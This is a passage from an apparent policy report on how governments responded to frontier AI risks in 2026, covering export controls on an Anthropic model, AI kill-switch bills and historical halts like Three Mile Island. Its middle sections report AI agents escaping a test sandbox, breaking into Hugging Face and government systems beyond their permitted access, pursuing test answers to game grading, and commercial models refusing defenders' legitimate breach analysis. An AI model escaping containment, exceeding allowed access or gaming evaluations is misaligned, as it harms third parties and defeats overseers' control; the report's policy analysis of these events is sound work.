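It is doubtful that the law covers the use of an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg had published on June 16. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. Users of Fable 5 send prompts and receive answers without ever seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The department has classed cloud computing, which works in much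 the same way, as a service outside these controls. The department can reply that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk, so access gives away some of the technology.

The courts had little time to decide whether the controls were legal, because the department lifted them a week after a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23. Anthropic had obeyed at once, so a power of uncertain legality was enough for a short halt.

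The order was aimed at foreigners and became a general halt only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. A company that verified nationality could have kept serving Americans. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this and wanted the model gone for everyone. It cites an official who told Axios that the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and who wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems.

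The directive was a third-step measure on the scale of government responses because it suspended one company's products while rivals' products stayed on sale. It did not forbid Anthropic to train a successor, but it barred the company's foreign researchers from accessing the two models.

### The return of Fable 5 and the limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26 the department allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests.

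Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to notify officials of serious ways around those safeguards. Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect security risks and cooperate with the government, according to DW. Anthropic therefore got the restrictions on its current product lifted partly by accepting more review of future models.

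On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had not planned to restrict the model and did so at the White House's request, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, which cites Politico. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reported that OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, after a 12-day restriction that involved no published order.

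OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the government showed what could happen to a company that refused one. When a congressman asked in July what would compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global.

### The unpublished framework and the September accord

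The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, had asked for the document and sued in September to enforce its request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

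The administration's next step was public but had no legal force. On September 29, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

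Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The deadline for hiring external auditors is December 31.

An auditor can find fault with a company's controls, but the accord doesn't let the auditor or the government refuse a release, so it falls well short of licensing. If the government was moving towards a permanent licensing system in June, it did not move steadily in that direction.

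### Is it de facto licensing?

Analysts who disagree about most other things call the result licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) opposes any advance vetting of AI, but he considers the informal system worse in some ways than a formal one like drug approval, which has public standards and a means of appeal.

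In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the centre-left Center for American Progress, Adam Conner accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model. He objects to the system's secrecy and lack of a statute, and warns that officials could favour friendly companies or demand changes to what models say. Conner also wrote the later article on the framework's open questions, so the two are not independent opinions.

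In its June order, the administration describes the review as voluntary and says it is not licensing. Kessler pointed to the order as the current framework and told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". No statute requires a developer to seek approval, and nobody has published a rule under which the government could refuse it.

These controls could count as de facto licensing even without a statute. The GPT-5.6 release fits the term well because OpenAI had a product ready, held it back at the government's request, and launched it broadly after officials agreed. The Fable 5 directive fits less well because Anthropic had already launched the model without approval, and the government made it seek approval afterward.

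Together they are good evidence of de facto licensing in June and July 2026. The evidence for a lasting system is weaker, because it depends on a framework that outsiders cannot read and on how much companies still fear another letter. Developers may have kept waiting for permission since then, or officials may only have wanted time to prepare for two unusually capable models.

### Security measure or feud

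Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in a bitter dispute over safeguards the company had tried to insist on for military use of its Claude models. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company challenged the blacklisting in court. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the designation led some observers to suspect that the government was singling the company out in June.

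The technical evidence gives this suspicion some support. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. The company also reports that government testers judged both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If these claims are true, the flaw was a poor reason to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic is an interested party, but officials have not published evidence against its claims.

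The government's conduct added to the doubts. According to Rozenshtein, it reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

The administration's explanation starts with Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and, by his account, imposed export controls only after the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Kessler testified that the government based the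 decision on its own evaluation of the risk, though he said another part of the department was responsible for assessing models.

An export lawyer's analysis in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* supports acting before all the facts are in. Officials who believe foreigners might gain a dangerous capability can stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. This would justify a brief suspension even if the flaw turned out to be minor.

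Three other facts favour the security reading. Bessent and Powell had warned the banks two months before Fable 5 came out, so the concern predated June. Amazon, the source of the warning, had invested in Anthropic and had little to gain from seeing it humiliated. The government also restricted GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon.

The GPT-5.6 case is the strongest of the three because it shows that the administration wanted to control powerful models whoever made them. But OpenAI received a request and complied, while Anthropic ended up with an order that took its product away from everyone. A real fear of hacking probably explains why the government intervened at all, and distrust between the government and Anthropic may explain why it treated the company so harshly. Neither explanation involves casualties.

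### Can licensing come without casualties?

The government forced Fable 5 off the market three days after its release. The voluntary review came eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. The statutes that followed the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine took 22 to 27 months to take effect, and none required an authority's approval before a release. On this evidence, the government can begin to control the release of frontier models even when there have been no casualties. Several circumstances made that easier in 2026, but they might be missing next time.

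The models threatened the state itself. The June order begins with instructions to strengthen the defences of military and civilian government networks within 30 days, and the Treasury's first concern was the banking system. Officials responsible for these systems would have had to deal with an attack themselves, whereas families endangered by a chatbot that encourages teenagers to self-harm must persuade a legislature to act. A model equally dangerous to private citizens but not to government or finance might have received less attention.

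Past attacks had also made the threat believable. Human hackers had already disrupted hospitals, energy systems and government agencies, and Anthropic puts the cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year. Officials could judge from these attacks what hackers might do with thousands of unknown software flaws. They might find it harder to believe in a danger without precedent, such as an AI system that resists human control, and might want to see an accident before acting.

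The warning also depended on Anthropic, which tested Mythos, described its abilities in detail and briefed officials. If another developer had kept quiet about a similar model, the government might not have known to act, and if that developer had released the weights for anyone to download, the government could not have recalled them.

Washington already had the legal power to act, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits, but export controls were poorly suited to the task. They restrict foreigners' access to technology, so they cut off everyone only while companies cannot separate foreign users from American ones. They give the government no obvious way to stop an American company from training a dangerous model in the United States with American staff, so a halt to development would need some other legal authority.

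Lutnick imposed the controls with one letter and removed them with another after 18 days. Because the controls were so easy to impose and reverse, officials could act on an uncertain report and retreat if it proved exaggerated, as with a suspended permit. They also had reasons to retreat quickly. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. A ban also conflicted with the president's programme to sell American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the directive had shown that the strategy behind that programme was "no longer relevant" to the government's decision-makers.

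A licensing law, by contrast, needs majorities in both chambers of Congress, public standards and usually an agency to apply them. In June, when Mythos was widely known and Fable 5 was offline, Axios described Congress as "frozen" on AI ahead of the midterm elections. Members later introduced bills that would give the government clearer powers over frontier models, but none had passed by early December 2026. A demonstrated capability had not been enough to get a bill passed, and it might still take a disaster with casualties.

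## What followed when AI agents broke into other companies' systems?

In July 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody was killed or injured. OpenAI soon confirmed that its models were responsible and that no human had directed the attack. The aftermath gives some idea of how far governments will go when AI is clearly at fault and the harm is small.

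### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of actions on their own, without all the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products. OpenAI had designed the test environment to keep them off the internet, but agents found a way out and broke into other companies' systems to look for the answers to the exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also a public product. Most of the agents already had the correct answers but carried on because they were wrong about how OpenAI would grade them.

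The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as login credentials. OpenAI (2026) found that they had also used accounts at four other online services. The damage could have been much worse if they had tampered with Hugging Face's public models or datasets, because many developers build on software they download from the site, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of such tampering.

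Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. It could tell an AI agent was responsible, but not whose. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on their own network on July 19, connected it with the breach the next day, and disclosed the connection on July 21. Attribution therefore depended on OpenAI's records and its willingness to publish what it found. OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents getting forbidden internet access, and staff who looked into an alert on June 27 decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

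The cause of the breach was soon beyond dispute, but people drew different lessons from it. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Peter Wallich, a former employee of the UK government's AI Security Institute, used the same phrase in an interview for *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini it should be a "wake-up call". Commercial American models had refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack because the analysis looked too much like hacking, so the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders need open models without such restrictions.

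### Incidents disclosed later

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reported that the AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own hacking tests. These disclosures made it harder to treat the breach as one company's mistake.

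On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). At the Department of Education, the agents had found keys that let software developers retrieve government data, though they collected only public information. They had also taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, but OpenAI did not confirm this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach was still the most severe event the company had seen.

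### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House. The breach gave them a good occasion to introduce the bill, but they had already written it. The text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach. The sponsors also cited the June export controls on Anthropic's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

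The bill would cover an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The company operating the system must also offer it to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A start-up with an equally dangerous model but few customers would be exempt, although the Department of Homeland Security could revise the definitions every year.

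Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running and to cut off its users. They would report a "covered incident" to the department within 15 days of learning about it. Four kinds of event would count:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
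- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second requires a minimum amount of harm, so the department could act after a loss of control that hurt nobody. After determining that a covered incident had occurred and consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, it could order the company to restrict the model or shut it down. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

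This would be a statutory power to suspend one product, the third step on the scale of government responses. An emergency order would require an incident, whereas the Commerce Department acted on a risk in June, so the power would be narrower in that respect. The listed measures also don't expressly cover training a new model.

The bill might not have applied to the breach its sponsors cited. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses), and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they escaped. Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the breach involved a model OpenAI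 had not released.

The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. It could add that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale. But a department would be in a weak position if it had to win this argument during an emergency. Congress could remove the doubt by excluding only what happens inside the test environment.

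### What the other bills would do

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on the same day. It also predated the breach, since it grew out of a longer draft published in June. The bill came seven weeks after that draft, which the essay *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally. They would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow the plan. Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers themselves would not need a licence under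 this part of the bill to release a model. Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), whose text dates from June 23, would require certain developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department.

A Senate bill from 2025 comes closer to licensing models. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would require developers above a certain computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would also draw up options, including nationalization, for dealing with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Hawley was still promoting the bill in September 2026 as a way to formalize tests the administration was already doing informally.

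Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that month. According to a November article in *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The act would halt the development as well as the release of a whole class of technology. Casar had responded to the breach in July by calling for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of incidents, and by September he wanted a ban. But he had already been a vocal supporter of regulation, so his change of position is weak evidence of what would persuade a sceptic.

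### OpenAI's two voluntary pauses

OpenAI stopped part of its own development work, though no government required it to. On August 18 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The breach alone might have led to a shorter pause, or to none.

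Anthropic's response supports that doubt. It had reported similar incidents, but said in August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public, and a long pause by one would have given the other an advantage.

The second pause followed a smaller incident. On September 20 an OpenAI agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case, the formal argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused the training and evaluation of all its most capable models. It resumed on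 October 1, according to the account it published in November.

These pauses restricted development more than any government order of 2026, since even the June directive had left Anthropic free to train a successor. They also show that a company can stop over an incident that harms nobody outside the company. But OpenAI chose when to stop and what to pause, and its competitors could carry on. It also left itself to judge when to resume, promising to do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

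### Why Congress passed nothing

By mid-September leading members of Congress said that no AI safety law was close. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, said that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November midterm elections and probably also in the session after them (Everett and Gold, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026). He planned to ask the Senate to pass a more modest measure by unanimous consent, with a kill switch that the companies would control. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told Roll Call that he saw no solution ready for a vote (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

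Besides the shortage of time, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed new restrictions. Trump called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson said that companies could police themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. In late September Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported.

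Supporters of regulation also disagreed with one another. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in several areas, including audits and incident reporting. Some safety advocates and Democrats did not support it for that reason. In November Trahan published an outline that would instead let states keep stricter laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of the month that no revised text had followed.

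In Kingdon's terms, the breach strengthened the problem stream and remedies were ready in the policy stream, but the politics stream was unfavourable. Congress can act without deaths. In 2025 it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act almost unanimously, although the abuse had killed nobody in the cases that prompted the law. But that abuse had identifiable victims, and the president's wife campaigned for the law. The main victim of the Hugging Face breach was a company, which did not ask for regulation. Casualties might make up for a lack of presidential support, but nothing in the 2026 record tests this.

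The administration's restraint is harder to explain. In June it had shut off Anthropic's models over a flaw that had caused no known harm, yet it issued no comparable order after OpenAI's break-in. One practical difference is that OpenAI had already deactivated the research model, which had no customers, so an export control would have had no access to cut off. OpenAI also cooperated publicly with the victim. Neither fact explains why the government left GPT-5.6 Sol on the market, but the public version had safeguards that OpenAI did not use in the test.

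In early December the AI Kill Switch Act was still before the House Homeland Security Committee, and none of the other bills had become law. Prospects were better for the next Congress, because Democrats had won control of the House and in November had elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post there. Lieu still hoped to pass his bill before the current Congress ended. Casar's priority for the next Congress was a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), a much narrower ban than the one he had proposed with Sanders.

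### Investigations in Washington and Brussels

Officials who already had investigative powers used them while Congress debated. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face breach, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. These inquiries belong on the first step of the scale.

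The European Commission could go further, because it can order a general-purpose model off the European market and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission was planning to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research leaves the Commission without authority over internal tests, according to The Next Web.

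Wallich told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation does not cover models used only inside the companies that build them. The AI Kill Switch Act has much the same gap. Lawmakers have generally attached duties to products and customers, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face came mainly from a model that was never going to be a product. A regulator might know who was responsible and strongly want to act, but have no power to do so until the model goes on sale.

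### Casualty figures in legislation

Lawmakers have defined how much harm they consider catastrophic. In September 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier models, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. New York followed with the RAISE Act. China's rules on industrial accidents predate modern AI but can be compared with these laws because China's emergency plans sort disasters by similar figures.

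| Measure | Deaths or injuries | Damage | What the figure is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million | Defined harms that developers had to take reasonable care to prevent |
| SB 53, California, in force since January 2026 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Defines the risks that large developers must assess and plan for |
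| RAISE Act, New York, as passed by the legislature in 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Defined harms that developers had to guard against |
| FRONTIER Act, before Congress | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Defines the risks that developers' plans and assessments must address |
| AI Kill Switch Act, before Congress | At least 10 people killed | At least $100 million | One of several events that must be reported and that allow a shutdown order |
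| China's top tier for industrial accidents | At least 30 people killed or 100 seriously injured | At least 100 million yuan, about $14 million | Puts the central government in charge of the investigation |

These six judgments are not independent, because the FRONTIER Act repeats California's figures and much of its wording, and New York's RAISE Act was brought close to California's law by amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul after the legislature had passed it. The American figures also apply only to harm with certain causes. Under California's SB 53, for example, the deaths must come from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. A thousand separate suicides after conversations with a chatbot would not meet that definition.

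Reaching one of these figures does not trigger a halt. SB 1047 used its figures to define critical harm, and would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing it. Most of the other figures work the same way or trigger a report. Only the AI Kill Switch Act links a number of deaths to a power to shut a model down, and officials could still choose not to use that power.

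The reporting duties can also miss an event like the Hugging Face breach. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, whereas the FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control. If a model escaped its developer's control and killed 60 people, nothing in SB 53 would take the model out of use. The developer would have 15 days to report the incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives were still in imminent danger.

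## What has it taken to halt other technologies?

Regulators have halted technologies over accidents much smaller than the disasters described in American AI bills. The best-known case is the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, which killed nobody. It led to a limited, temporary halt. Orders for new reactors had collapsed several years earlier, although many people believe the accident ended the building of nuclear power plants in the United States.

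### The accident at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped working. The reactor shut down automatically, but its core kept giving off heat and the pressure in the cooling system rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open. The control panel showed it as closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam.

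The operators also had no gauge for the water level around the core. They relied on the level in a connected tank, which looked high, and cut back the emergency cooling water because they feared the tank would fill completely. They turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The water level around the core dropped, and about half the core melted.

The steel vessel around the core at Three Mile Island did not fail, and very little dangerous radiation escaped from the building. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. The highest possible dose at the edge of the site was under 100 millirem, no more than residents receive from natural sources in a year.

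The accident caused no immediate deaths, and a federal team estimated that it would eventually cause about one fatal cancer among people living within 50 miles. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history sponsored by the commission, describes the later dispute over this estimate. Researchers at the University of North Carolina argued in 1997 that the radiation releases had been larger and had increased leukaemia and lung cancer. A University of Pittsburgh team followed more than 32,000 people who had lived within five miles of the plant and found virtually no difference between expected and observed cancer by 1998.

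During the crisis, officials had little reliable information and contradicted one another. On the Friday, Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children near the plant to leave. Joseph Hendrie, who chaired the NRC, compared himself and Thornburgh to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". He then worried that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor vessel might explode. By Sunday the NRC had worked out that the vessel held too little oxygen for an explosion, but headlines had already alarmed the public. About 144,000 people left the area over five days, according to the NRC.

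Many Americans had just seen a similar accident in *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown and a power company's attempt to hide it. The film had opened in more than 600 cinemas on March 16, 12 days before the real accident. In it, a physicist warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. The film's effect on public opinion is impossible to separate from that of the accident, but the film had given people a vivid idea of how the accident might end.

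Nobody knew during the crisis that the core had melted. Engineers found strong evidence of it only in 1985, and Walker believes officials would have ordered a full evacuation if they had known. In 1979 the government was therefore responding to what it thought was a milder accident.

A serious accident four years earlier had not led to such a response. In March 1975 a technician looking for air leaks with a lighted candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, but the commission issued seven full-power operating licences the following year. Residents did not leave in large numbers, and the public did not spend days unsure whether there would be an explosion.

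### The pause in licensing

After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for new plants. It also had utilities temporarily shut down other reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer of the damaged one, for safety changes. Most of the country's reactors kept running.

The pause on loading fuel and testing at low power lasted about ten months, until February 1980. The commission issued the first new full-power licence that August, 17 months after the accident, and more than 40 others over the next nine years.

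President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its members considered recommending a stop to new construction permits until the president and Congress had time to consider the findings of the investigations. Kemeny (1979), in *Supplemental Views*, records that six members voted for the proposal, four voted against it and two abstained, leaving it one vote short of the seven it needed. Kemeny supported it, along with a stronger version that won only four votes.

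The inquiry instead advised regulators to consider new safety measures case by case before issuing a permit or licence, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Comments on the Pause in Licensing* (1979). In December, Carter accepted that the commission needed time to improve safety and endorsed the pause, but he urged the commission to end it within six months. He rejected a long moratorium because each reactor could save 35,000 barrels of oil a day, according to an NRC document. Oil was then scarce and expensive.

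The longest halt affected a single undamaged reactor, the plant's first unit. It was closed for refuelling on the day of the accident, and the commission kept it closed for more than six years. The owner's conduct added to the delay. Two shift supervisors had cheated in their licensing examinations, and the company that ran the plant pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over false leak tests. The commission voted four to one in May 1985 to allow a restart, and the unit reopened that October.

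The industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which started work in January 1980 with an $11 million budget from the utilities. Its staff inspected and rated plants, and executives whose plants did badly had to face their peers. When inspectors discovered in 1987 that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty, the institute pressed the owner's board into replacing the company's chief executive.

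In an October 2026 opinion article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj recommends that AI companies regulate themselves as the nuclear industry does, since a disaster at one could damage them all. But the institute that inspected nuclear plants for the industry had a powerful regulator behind it. The government closed the Peach Bottom plant for two years because operators were sleeping on the job, although they had caused no accident. AI companies could copy the inspections more easily than the threat of a government shutdown.

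Other governments responded with safety reviews, and people in Germany demonstrated against nuclear power, but no treaty followed. According to the newsletter The Option Space, this was partly because the accident harmed no other country.

### Did the accident end reactor building?

American utilities' orders for nuclear reactors fell 95% before the Three Mile Island accident, from 42 in 1973 to two in 1978, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

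| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–74 | 108 | 16 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979–82 | 0 | 48 |
| 1983–2003 | 0 | 23 |

Utilities therefore made 53 of the 124 cancellations before 1979. Walker's counts of orders differ slightly, but they show the same collapse.

The decline began with the oil crisis of 1973. Rising fuel prices and inflation left utilities with less money and made borrowing for construction more expensive. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than expected because the economy was weak. Reactors suffered more than coal plants because they cost more to build. By late 1975, utilities had postponed 122 of 191 planned reactors. In 1973 the government had expected more than 1,000 reactors by 2000, but five years later it expected 500 at most. *Business Week* warned in March 1978, a year before the accident, that the industry might collapse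 within a decade.

The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined the reasons utilities gave for cancelling 100 reactors by the end of 1982. Lower forecasts of demand caused or contributed to about half of the cancellations. A shortage of finance was the only reason given for five and one of several for 39 more. Changing regulations and licensing delays contributed to 37 but were never the only reason. Utilities had an interest in blaming regulators, but the importance of finance and demand is consistent with orders already falling before 1979.

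Political opposition also came before the accident at Three Mile Island. Rhode Island restricted reactor construction in 1974 and California in 1976, mainly because there was no permanent place to store nuclear waste, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). Later restrictions in other states were partly a response to the accident.

The strongest evidence that the accident mattered is that orders never recovered. New safety rules made plants more expensive to build and run, and for the first time more Americans opposed building new reactors than supported it. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a statistical analysis that associates the accident with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide. That association cannot show how much construction the weak economy would have stopped anyway. The World Nuclear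 Association, which represents the industry and so has a reason to play down the role of safety concerns, says in *Nuclear Power in the USA* that no new reactor construction started in the country from 1977 until 2013, and mainly blames cheaper gas and earlier delays.

Meanwhile, utilities finished many of the plants they had already begun, and the number of reactors licensed to operate rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990. The accident probably made a recovery in orders much less likely, but the slump had begun before it and the industry kept operating. An accident of the same size would probably do less lasting damage to an industry with growing demand.

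### The Cutter polio vaccine

The US government licensed the polio vaccine on April 12, 1955. Americans badly wanted it because parents had feared the disease every summer. Hundreds of thousands of children soon received doses from Cutter Laboratories, one of several manufacturers. On April 25, doctors in Chicago saw a vaccinated infant with paralysis, and California reported five more cases the next day. All six children had received Cutter's vaccine.

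On April 27 the surgeon general, Leonard Scheele, asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine, and the company did so at once. The government licensed vaccine makers, so Cutter had little reason to resist the request. On May 7 Scheele recommended suspending vaccination with every manufacturer's product while officials checked the factories. Officials began releasing vaccine again about a week later, though stricter tests kept it in short supply.

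Some of Cutter's batches contained live virus that manufacturing should have killed. By later counts, about 160 to 200 people were paralysed and 10 or 11 died. Most of the paralysed had caught polio from vaccinated children. When Scheele acted, he knew of only six cases, but he had good reason to expect more because so many children had received the same vaccine. Paralysis often began in the arm where the child had been injected, which clearly pointed to the vaccine.

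The government suspended all polio vaccination only briefly because the polio season was approaching and children had no other protection. Officials had to find out quickly which manufacturers' vaccines were safe.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

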